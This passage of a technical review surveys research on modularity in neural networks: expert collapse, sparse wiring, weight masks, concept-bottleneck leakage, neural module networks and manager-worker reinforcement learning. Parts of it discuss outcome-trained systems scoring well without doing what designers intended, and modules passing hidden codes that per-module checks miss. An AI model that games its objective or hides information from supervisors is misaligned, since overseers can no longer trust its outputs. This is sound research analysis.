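Modules can have equal shares of the work without specialising, though. If a router gave each of four modules a quarter of the work on every rule, there would be no collapse, but no specialisation either. The *alignment* measure is designed to detect this. It takes a table of how much each module contributes to each rule and calculates its distance from the nearest perfect one-to-one matching. Apart from a scaling factor, the result is the average share of a rule's work that goes to modules other than the one matched to it, so a lower score is better, despite the name. For the router in this example, that share is 75%.

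Collapse always implies some misalignment. In the 40-30-20-10 example, a perfect matching would give each module 25% of the work. The two busiest modules do 15 and 5 percentage points more than that, so at least 20% of the work goes to the wrong module.

Both problems grew with the number of rules. The trained routers matched modules to rules better than random routing did, but far less well than the oracle. They also showed collapse, which random routing does not. A label-only router helped slightly.

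### Why collapse reinforces itself

The weighted sum explains much of this. When the network makes an error, the correction that reaches each module's output is multiplied by that module's weight, so a module with a weight of 0.4 gets a correction four times as strong as one with a weight of 0.1. It improves faster, the router learns to give it more weight, and it improves faster still. A chance difference at the start of training can therefore become permanent. The effect is stronger if the router selects a few modules and switches off the rest, because a module that is never selected gets no correction.

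Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, note that researchers had often given this explanation. They found that collapsed models fitted the data worse than models that used their modules fully. Collapse is therefore a failure by the standard of the governing objective, rather than a sign that the network did not need all its modules. Training on the error signal improves each module from its current state, which may not lead to the best division of labour.

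Their solution alternates between two stages. The algorithm first holds the network fixed, tries several choices of module for each example, and keeps the one that works best. It then holds those choices fixed while it trains the modules and the router for many steps. In a toy problem where half the data points were rotated and the other half rescaled, one module learned the rotation, the other learned the rescaling, and the router always chose correctly.

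The training method also mattered on real text. Kirsch and colleagues measured how well small networks predicted the next word in a collection of news text, using perplexity, for which lower is better. Their method reached about 230 with 15 modules, one of which ran at a time, while a network with a single fixed module reached 247. A standard method that adds noise to the router's scores and runs the four highest-scoring modules reached 423, much worse than the single fixed module. On image classification, however, their method improved accuracy only on the training images, because the router relied on incidental features of those images.

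*Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) takes the same alternating approach further. Two experts of different designs were given points, some arranged along a line and others in a ring, and the method recovered the ideal split exactly. But this problem and Kirsch and colleagues' toy problem each had only two parts, and Mittal and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty comes with more parts.

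Builders of large models more often use load balancing, which rewards the router for using all the experts about equally. This helps prevent collapse, but a router can use the experts equally without any of them specialising.

### Sparse wiring between modules

Another option is to restrict how much the modules can communicate. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two modules of 100 neurons each and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The modules could divide this work by each recognising its own digit and sending the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

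There are 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the modules, and Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ that existed, from a single connection to all of them. They measured structural modularity by

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which is 0 when every connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections disappear.

They used three tests of functional specialisation:

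- They retrained a small output layer to name each digit from one module's activity, after squeezing that activity through five neurons. A specialised module should support this for its own digit and not for the other.
- They searched for the weights that mattered most for recognising each digit and counted how many were in each module.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how much each module's activity changed.

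At $Q = 0.35$, a high degree of structural modularity, the tests showed little or no specialisation. By the formula, about 18% of the possible connections remain at this level, or roughly 1,800 in each direction, although the task requires only one bit to pass between modules. On the retraining and activity tests, specialisation began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the connections left. On the weight test, it rose more gradually, with no large increase until $Q$ reached about 0.4. Information about each digit was leaking into the other module, well beyond the one bit required. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that specialisation might have appeared only at such extremes because the required message was so small.

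The journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), used modules of 25 neurons and replaced the weight test with ablation. Specialisation was still weak at values of $Q$ above 0.4. Modules specialised more when they had few neurons or few connections between them, and less when the two digits tended to be the same or when both modules received both images. This makes sense because a module with plenty of neurons and both images can do the whole task, and nothing in the governing objective discourages it from doing so.

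Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single pair of digits. When the modules had many connections, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate, so testing a module before that point would lead to a different conclusion than testing it afterwards. When each module had its own output, one module's output often determined all the decisions while the other module supplied context. This is arguably also a division of labour, but it scored as low specialisation on the tests because the deciding module needed information about both digits.

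*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) suggests that partial separation may not be enough to make modules specialise. This theoretical paper analyses simplified networks that can compute only linear functions. In one example, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, and each has a unique position. A network can learn some of the required outputs from the three features, which takes as few as three well-chosen examples, or from the positions, which takes all eight. The paper proves that an ordinary network always learns a mixture of the two. Giving the two kinds of output separate modules does not prevent this if the modules still receive both kinds of input. A module learned the pure three-feature solution only when the architecture perfectly separated both the inputs and the outputs.

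They then trained nonlinear networks on images of three digits side by side. The networks had to name each digit and assign the whole number to one of a thousand categories. With shared layers, the whole-number task interfered with the digit task. With two separate sets of layers, each half the size, the network named the digits in new images almost perfectly. But the researchers chose this separation, so the experiment shows that a good division helps without showing that training can find one.

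### Weight masks and the reuse of functions

Modules can also specialise without giving engineers much of what they want from modularity. Suppose a network must compute both $a+b$ and $c+d$. A well-organised network would learn to add once and use the same adder for both sums. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) tested whether ordinary networks do this.

They freeze the weights of a trained network and attach an on-off switch to each weight. They then train only the switches, on one part of the task, with a penalty for every weight left on. The weights that stay on form a *mask*, which picks out a subnetwork sufficient for that part. Reversing all the switches ablates that subnetwork and leaves everything else.

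In a recurrent network that had learned both sums perfectly, removing the weights for $a+b$ cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on $c+d$ at 100%. A feedforward network separated the sums less cleanly, with accuracies of 20% and 94%. Both sums are addition, so the recurrent network had learned the same function twice, in different places. It still does extremely well on *selectivity*, the degree to which an ablation harms one function and spares the others. Repairing a fault in one adder, or improving it with new data, would do nothing for the other.

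The networks did partly separate different functions. When one network had to add or multiply the same inputs, the two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They tentatively suggest that this is because reusing an adder requires bringing data to it from several places in a common format. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data, so the same weights must both move and transform it.

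A shortage of free weights also encouraged sharing in a network that learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. The network could have learned a new first layer for each task to unscramble the images and reused all its later layers, but it shared few weights between tasks until it began to run out of free ones.

They also tested a network that had learned to translate every type of command, such as "jump twice", into actions. They then trained a mask on a set of commands that included "jump" alone but left out its combinations with other words. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. A network with a general rule for "twice" would not have needed special weights for "jump twice".

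A weakness of masks is that training one can find a subnetwork that performs well even in a network with random weights. Béna and Goodman checked for this and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks. The reversed masks are still stronger evidence, because they show what the trained network loses without that subnetwork.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied the method to larger image and language models. One task was to pick the odd one out of four images, where the other three each showed one shape inside another and touching it. In many of the models, they found a subnetwork that handled one of the two conditions, such as whether the shapes touched. Removing it did much less damage to the model's handling of the other condition, although the separation was rarely perfect. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in language models.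 So models of this size often break a task into parts, but the experiment did not test whether they reuse a part elsewhere.

### Adding pressure to specialise

Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need some further push to specialise, and more recent experiments have tried several. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic operations at once, penalising the size of the weights to drive unnecessary ones towards zero. They scored how concentrated each weight's influence was on a single operation. In the deepest hidden layer, the typical score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The earliest layer remained largely shared between operations.

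They also extracted the subnetworks for addition and multiplication and fed the output of one into the other. With no retraining, the pair computed $a(a+b)$ as well as the full network did, provided the penalty had been strong. Recombination also worked without the penalty, but only with much larger subnetworks. Csordás and colleagues failed to find similar reuse, but in this experiment the researchers moved the data between the subnetworks themselves, a step that Csordás and colleagues suspect is difficult for networks, and all the operations used the same input format.

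Other methods encourage modularity in different ways. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) used a penalty inspired by noise in neurons, and found that the modular layers learned the correct component functions up to a scaling factor. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made modules compete by using one training term that concentrates each input on a few modules and another that sends different inputs to different modules. All these methods add something to the governing objective, so they support the view that the objective alone is not enough to make modules specialise.

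Tests that remove individual neurons can also miss specialisation. If one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activity and another depends on the difference, removing either neuron damages both functions, but erasing only the sum leaves the difference intact. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separations of this kind in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They took two unrelated tasks and scored how well an ablation could disrupt either one while sparing the other. In one type of network, removing neurons scored 0.00, while removing combinations of activity scored between 0.37 and 0.47.

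Some earlier studies that found networks "not modular" may therefore have underestimated their modularity. But separable combinations of neurons are a weaker kind of modularity than engineers usually want. They help with inspecting a network or editing one function, but a function computed from the sum of two neurons still needs both neurons to run.

### From synthetic rules to large models

When researchers know the rules behind a task, they can say with confidence that a network divided its work badly, which is almost impossible with ordinary text. But the tasks are artificial. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that their rules were linear and free of noise, the supply of data was unlimited, the number of modules always matched the number of rules, and they did not tune the training settings. Their routers also blended the outputs of all the modules, whereas a large mixture-of-experts model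 runs only a few experts for each word. Some of these differences probably made specialisation easier and others may have made it harder, so the size of the gap between the oracle and the trained networks does not carry over to large models.

Large models also have no official list of rules to compare their modules against. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained experts to reconstruct drawings without labels. The experts divided the drawings by appearance, so some cats that looked like faces went to the expert for faces. This division matches the human categories poorly, but it may work well for reconstructing drawings. Theory does not fill this gap yet, since *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists how routers and experts adapt to each other during end-to-end training as an open question.

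Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, provide direct evidence that large models specialise more than the small experiments might suggest. They studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks involving language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they disrupted the most important 0.1% of a set of neurons. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and by only 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, showed only a broad division between language and everything else.

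The specialised neurons in that study were spread across the models' layers, and the researchers had to search for them after training. A separate question is whether modules that designers build into a model take on distinct functions. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested families of experts in a large model against random groups of the same size and found only one genuine module among the apparent ones.

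## Experiments on modules trained separately or together

The small networks in those experiments learned from the governing objective alone and found only part of a sensible division of labour. A designer who already knows what each module should do can supply labelled examples of its job. The designer can then either train the modules separately on those examples or train them together on the governing objective, with the labels as an extra objective.

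The *concept bottleneck model* allows a fair comparison because researchers can train the same two modules separately or together. The first module, $g$, takes an image $x$ and predicts a list of named concepts $c$, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". The second, $f$, predicts the answer $y$ from those concepts alone. The whole model computes $f(g(x))$, and the list of concepts is the interface between the modules.

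### Three ways to train the same two modules

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared three training schemes in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Let $L_C$ measure errors in the concepts and $L_Y$ measure errors in the answer, both summed over the training examples.

- **Independent.** The first module minimises $L_C(g(x), c)$ and the second minimises $L_Y(f(c), y)$. The second module learns from true concepts, although in use it will receive predicted ones.
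- **Sequential.** The first module trains in the same way and then stays fixed. The second minimises $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$, so it can adapt to the first module's mistakes.
- **Joint.** Both modules train at once to minimise $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$. The error in the answer now changes the first module too.

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight joint training gives to the concepts. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the sequential scheme.

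Koh and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in a collection of 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use to grade it. In the second, it identified which of 200 species a bird photograph showed, using 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The knee errors below are root-mean-square errors in grade points, and the bird errors are the share of photographs that the model got wrong.

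| Training | Knee error | Bird error | Bird error, shifted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.482 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.496 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.627 |
| Ordinary network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 0.162 | not tested |

On the x-rays, separate training did not increase the error. The sequential model was slightly better than the ordinary network and could match it with only about a quarter of the data. On the birds, separate training raised the error by nearly 7 percentage points, and joint training removed most of that increase.

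Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that a classifier given the true bird attributes identifies the species perfectly, so the list of attributes was not to blame. But the separately trained first module got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or about four of the 112 in each photograph. Its local objective counts every attribute equally, so it penalises a mistake that confuses two species no more than a harmless one. The depth estimator, scored in pixels, had the same problem.

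The network in the last row of the table learned to predict the concepts as a side task but did not have to base its answer on them, and it had the lowest bird error. The concept labels therefore helped, but requiring a network to base its answer on the predicted concepts raised the error.

For the robustness test in the last column, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network had learned to use the background and got 63% of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 48% to 50% wrong. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the first module was trained on each attribute against many backgrounds and was less likely to associate it with any one of them. The joint model did as well as the independent one, so the advantage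 came from the concepts and not from training the modules separately. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the concepts have names, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can correct that concept, and the second module then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

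The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections, but the best once all ten concepts were correct. Its second module had been trained on true concepts, so corrections gave it the kind of input it had learned from. The second modules in the other two schemes had been trained on predicted concepts and had adapted to the quirks of those predictions. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of 0.16 for the independently trained second module when it receives all the true concepts, so most of the original error came from predicting the concepts incorrectly from the x-rays.

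Corrections can also do harm. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$ instead of 1, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its predicted grades slightly less accurate. On the bird task, corrections helped the independent and sequential models but not the joint one. A variant of the joint model that passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores did improve with corrections, but its error before any corrections was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the original joint model.

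Accuracy did not predict these differences. The joint bird model made slightly fewer concept errors than the separately trained ones, 3.1% against 3.4%, and gave better answers. In the knee experiments, a simpler second module benefited less from corrections than a more complex one with similar accuracy, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. The bird results are also an optimistic estimate of how much human corrections would help, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

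### How joint training rewards leakage

The joint models probably responded so badly because of *leakage*, in which an interface carries information that its labels don't describe. A simple calculation shows why joint training encourages leakage.

Suppose two bird species both have black wings, and the second module cannot otherwise tell them apart. The first module outputs a probability for "black wings", and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. If it outputs 0.99 for one species and 0.90 for the other, it is right about the wings both times, but the second module can use the difference to identify the species.

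With the usual logarithmic loss, assigning probability $p$ to the correct answer gives a loss of $-\ln p$. Lowering the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the concept loss by about 0.095. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds, so this adds only about 0.001 to the total loss. Guessing between two species gives a loss of 0.69, and the second module can now avoid nearly all of it. Training will therefore tend to create this private code, even though nobody intended it and a check of concept accuracy would not detect it.

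This code is also why corrections fail. An expert who confirms that the wings are black sets the value to 1 for both species, which erases the information the second module was using.

Margeloiu and colleagues devised a test for leakage that does not require knowing how the leaked information is encoded. They trained knee models with only one concept at a time and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. A module that passes on only the concept cannot do much better than this predictor, since one concept gives limited information about the grade.

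| Model | Error with one concept (range over ten concepts) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concepts | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With only one concept, the joint model performed far better than information about that concept could explain, and almost as well as with all ten. Its single output, whatever the label, was close to a prediction of the grade.

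Margeloiu and colleagues also checked which parts of the picture affected each concept. The concept "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird in both the independent and joint models. The tools for such checks are imperfect, but the result is plausible because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes. A module could therefore learn to recognise the species and predict the wing pattern from that. Even a purely local objective doesn't guarantee that a module works in the intended way.

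### Leakage without joint training

In the sequential scheme, the first module trains without any information about the answer, so its training does not reward sending a code to the next module. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the sequential model performed about as well as the true concepts, but their figures show it doing slightly better for nine of the ten concepts and equally well for the other.

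In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain how this can happen. They trained a first module to answer two questions about handwritten digits, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", on images that contained no 4s or 5s. The true answer was always no, whether the digit was odd or even. A second module that used the first module's two scores to predict odd or even should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

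The scores carried information because they were graded rather than yes or no. A digit that looks a bit like a 4 gets a higher score than one that looks nothing like it, so the score also reflects where the image lies among all the others. The second module had learned to use this by-product of the first module's work to tell odd from even, although the first had not adapted to the second at all.

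Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The signs of two numbers determine the answer when they match, which happens half the time. Otherwise, yes and no are equally likely. A model using only those two signs would therefore score 0.875 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A joint model with labels for only two of the signs scored 0.999 because its values for those two concepts also encoded the third sign.

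Adding an unlabelled output for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the new output did not consistently learn that concept and the labelled outputs remained mixed. Removing the correlations between concepts was not enough either, since uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

Rounding every concept to yes or no removes fine gradations in its value, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe the data quite well. It is safest to both round the concepts and train the second module only on their true values. That module then cannot learn a code, even if the first module's mistakes contain one.

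### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing what a predicted concept reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals. For concept $i$, their score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted concept and $c_i$ the true one. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. Suppose yes and no are equally common answers, so that the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the true concept matches the answer 75% of the time, whichever answer is correct, it supplies 0.19 bits. If a predicted concept matches 90% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits. The leakage score is the difference, 0.34. A second score measures in the same way how much extra the predicted concepts reveal about each other.

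These scores detect problems that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 and the other with 0.01. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ was unaffected, while the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell 67 percentage points short of a classifier trained on true concepts.

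Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and the damage from full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but never reached zero in the jointly trained models. It was usually higher when concepts were missing, or when the second module was too simple to compute the answer from the true concepts.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage differently, as how much the predicted concepts reveal about the answer to someone who already knows all the true concepts, $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$. This is closer to the everyday meaning of leakage, but estimating it requires two extra classifiers, and some estimates on small synthetic datasets were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

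A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs, and one had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Removing leakage or making it safe

The direct remedy is to penalise leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) added such a penalty and reduced leakage about the answer from 0.208 to 0.145, while errors in the concepts fell by half.

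Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead confine leakage to where people can see it. Their second module is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. They first build the tree from true concepts. Where those concepts aren't enough to separate the answers, they add questions about the first module's exact scores. Leakage then appears as extra branches and doesn't affect cases that the true concepts settle.

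Rearranging the concepts may also reduce leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single list of concepts with a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. This is a hierarchy only in Simon's sense of parts within parts. In a flat list, enough random, meaningless concepts can preserve all the information needed to classify the images. The paper proves that a tree with $m$ decisions needs about $m$ times as many, which makes this type of leakage harder. The proof covers only random concepts, not those a network might learn to misuse.

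Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against removing leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage must therefore often be inaccurate. With only 22 concepts for the birds, an independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A model that also passed 500 unlabelled numbers to its second module was 73.3% accurate, and predicted the 22 concepts almost as well.

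Such a model might ignore its concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a training term that measures the error in the answer after all the predicted concepts have been replaced with true ones. The second module therefore has to learn to use true concepts alongside the unlabelled numbers. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted inputs with those of the independently trained model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 2.0 without the extra term. Two independently trained models with different random starting points shared 4.5.

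However, experts will rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models with 50 concepts and corrected them one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections.

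The likely cause resembles Wu and colleagues' example of mistakes that cancel out, in that the unlabelled numbers may compensate for a mistake in a concept. If an expert corrects the concept, the compensation remains and pushes the answer too far the other way. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse, which reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The harm was usually small, with an average worst increase in the loss of 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it. Even so, a doctor who corrects one concept cannot be sure that the correction helps.

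### Modules named for a job

Unlike a concept bottleneck, which has only one interface, *neural module networks* have many. A parser decides which modules to use for each question, so the arrangement is hierarchical. For the sentence "all the dogs are black", one module should find the dogs, another should keep only the black ones, and a third should count both groups. The answer is yes if the counts are equal. The resulting program explains how the network reached its answer only if each module performs the task it is named after.

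Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked this on two datasets. In NLVR2, the network decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. In DROP, it answers questions about a passage, which often require comparing or adding numbers. Training used the final answers, with no labels for what the individual modules should output.

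To measure *faithfulness*, people marked the correct output for each module. In 536 NLVR2 examples, they drew boxes around the right objects. The score combines the share of a module's chosen boxes that were right with the share of the right boxes that it found. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the system that proposed the boxes missed some objects.

The most accurate modular network scored only 0.11 for faithfulness, even though the researchers had given it the correct program for every sentence. Some modules had taken over parts of other modules' tasks. In one example, the network correctly answered that not all the dogs were black, but its "find" module missed a dog because it was also doing part of the filtering. The counting module received the image features as well as the other modules' outputs, so it could do their work and leave them with nothing to learn.

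Subramanian and colleagues tried three changes. They replaced the counter with a very simple one that had no access to the image features. They withheld the rest of the sentence from each module, so that a module used to find llamas could not also detect "eating". And they trained the "find" and "filter" modules beforehand on labelled objects from another dataset.

| NLVR2 network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness |
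|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Simple counter | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Simple counter, hidden context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Simple counter, labelled training | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Simple counter, both | 68.7 | 0.47 |

A comparable network with no modules reached 71.7%. The labelled training improved faithfulness without lowering accuracy, so the loss in accuracy came from restricting what the modules could see and do. With all three changes, faithfulness scores rose from 0.12 to 0.52 for "find" and from 0.20 to 0.41 for "filter", but fell from 0.27 to 0.21 for "relocate", which had no labelled training.

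On DROP, extra supervision had no such cost. The researchers measured how far each module's attention was from the right words, so a lower score is better. Labels for the modules that pick out numbers and dates improved the average from 11.2 to 6.5, and the quality of the answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Other modules improved as well, including "find", which had no labels of its own. By contrast, a module that could answer directly from the passage, bypassing all the others, raised answer quality from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5. (These two networks had no example programs to learn from, so their scores are lower.)

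On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to generalise best to new combinations of steps. Supervising the modules did help on DROP, where Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested them on minimums and "less than". It raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3, a much larger effect than it had on familiar questions. With one positive and one negative result, it is hard to say when faithful modules will improve generalisation.

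### The argument for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun make a general case for giving components jobs that people can understand in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). The post explains the approach of their organisation, Ought, which was building the AI research assistant Elicit. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers divide a task into steps that people understand, and supervise each step. At the other, they supervise only the final result, and training can result in any use of the components.

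Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer the first approach for two main reasons. For many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, nobody can score the result in time to train on it, but people can judge whether each step is sensible. And a system trained only on results may learn to score well without doing what its designers wanted, which becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

The usual reply, as in the debate over self-driving cars, is that steps written by people reduce performance. A commenter on the post added that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it specifying the outcome than improving a complicated modular process.

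The experiments support the reply about performance only in some cases. Supervising the parts did not reduce performance on the knee x-rays or DROP, but reduced it by 2.5 percentage points on NLVR2 and nearly 7 points on the birds. With only 22 bird concepts, the model without leakage was 26 points less accurate than the one with a side channel. The size of the drop seems to depend on how completely people can describe the information that must pass between the modules, and on how well the first module can supply it. Radiologists had already worked out the concepts for grading arthritis, so the designers of the knee model could use those.

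The results also support the commenter to some extent. On birds, the most accurate model that used the attribute labels was an ordinary network that learned to predict them as a side task. This improved the final result without making the model depend on the attributes. But that network offers no way to correct a concept, and none of these experiments compared spending human effort on steps with spending the same amount on outcomes.

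Leakage is a more serious problem for Stuhlmüller and Byun's approach than the loss of accuracy. A supervisor checking each module's output would have approved both of Parisini and colleagues' models of 3D shapes, since every concept and answer was right, but one model depended on a hidden code. So checking each module's output is not enough if the modules also train together on the outcome. The supervisor must either prevent later modules from learning to use anything beyond the labelled content, as independent training on true concepts does, or test what happens when that content changes.

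These experiments provide little evidence about the case that matters most to Stuhlmüller and Byun. Their argument is strongest when nobody can check the final answer, but every experiment had a correct answer to train on or test against. Without a checkable answer, a designer cannot train the modules jointly on the outcome or compare the accuracy of the two approaches.

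## Experiments on what a higher level adds

In the concept bottleneck and module-network experiments, people specified what some or all of the modules should produce. A hierarchy does not need such labels if a higher module sets goals for a lower one and both learn by trial and error. These hierarchies have solved tasks on which flat systems made almost no progress. But adding a hierarchy usually changes other things too, such as by altering exploration or using more computation, and researchers have spent several years working out which changes produce the gains.

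### Managers and workers

The idea of a manager that sets subgoals for a worker comes from *feudal reinforcement learning*, which the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) traces to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. In a typical version, the manager sets a new subgoal every ten steps, such as a point two metres to the north, and the worker loses reward at each step in proportion to its distance from that point. The worker can therefore meet its local objective even if the manager chooses a useless subgoal.

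Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a version that needs no human description of the subgoals. Their manager turns the screen of a video game into a list of numbers, $s_t$, and outputs a direction, $g_t$, in which those numbers should change over the next $c = 10$ steps. The worker chooses every action and receives an extra reward for following recent directions:

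$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\ g_{t-i})$$

The cosine is 1 if the numbers changed in exactly the direction the manager set, about 0.71 if the change was 45 degrees off, and $-1$ if it was in the opposite direction. The worker maximises a weighted sum of this reward and the game's reward. The manager learns only from the game's reward, and no error signal passes from the worker to the manager.

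Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that training the whole network end to end, though simpler, would leave the manager's goals as internal numbers with no particular meaning. They also note a problem with *options*, a related design in which the upper level picks one of several learned lower-level policies. When options learn end to end, one often ends up doing the whole task, or the upper level switches between them at every step. The first outcome is much like the collapse of modules in small networks.

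To test their argument, they trained the same architecture end to end, with no subgoal reward. It learned to some extent but scored much lower. A worker that received only the subgoal reward did better than the end-to-end version, but worse than a worker that received both rewards. So the worker needed a local objective but also benefited from the governing one. The comparison with the end-to-end version doesn't isolate the effect of the subgoal reward, because that version also trained its manager differently. Another variant, which trained the manager by a standard method, also did much worse, so the manager's learning rule probably explains part of the gap.

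The full system's advantage over a flat agent was largest in games that require long-term planning. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the flat agent took more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points and stayed there until about 900 million. The hierarchical agent passed that score in under 200 million steps and eventually scored up to 2,600. But the flat agent did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Shortening the manager's horizon from ten steps to one hurt performance less than the other changes did, so planning at a slower pace cannot fully explain the advantage.

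### Four explanations for the gains

A flat policy that decides at every step can be optimal when the agent can observe everything relevant. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) separates four possible reasons why hierarchies still do better in practice.

| | Each decision lasts many steps | Decisions concern meaningful things |
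|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | Information about rewards travels back faster | The value of "go north" is easier to learn than the value of a force on one joint |
| **Exploration** | Random choices carry the agent further | Random destinations are more useful than random joint movements |

Decisions that last several steps help an agent explore because they take it further from where it started. An agent that moves left or right at random for 100 steps typically ends up about 10 steps from its starting point. If it keeps to each choice for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away.

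A simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, or push a small block to a target, with and without a maze. Flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million training steps. In the best hierarchical method, HIRO, a manager gave the worker a new position to reach every ten steps.

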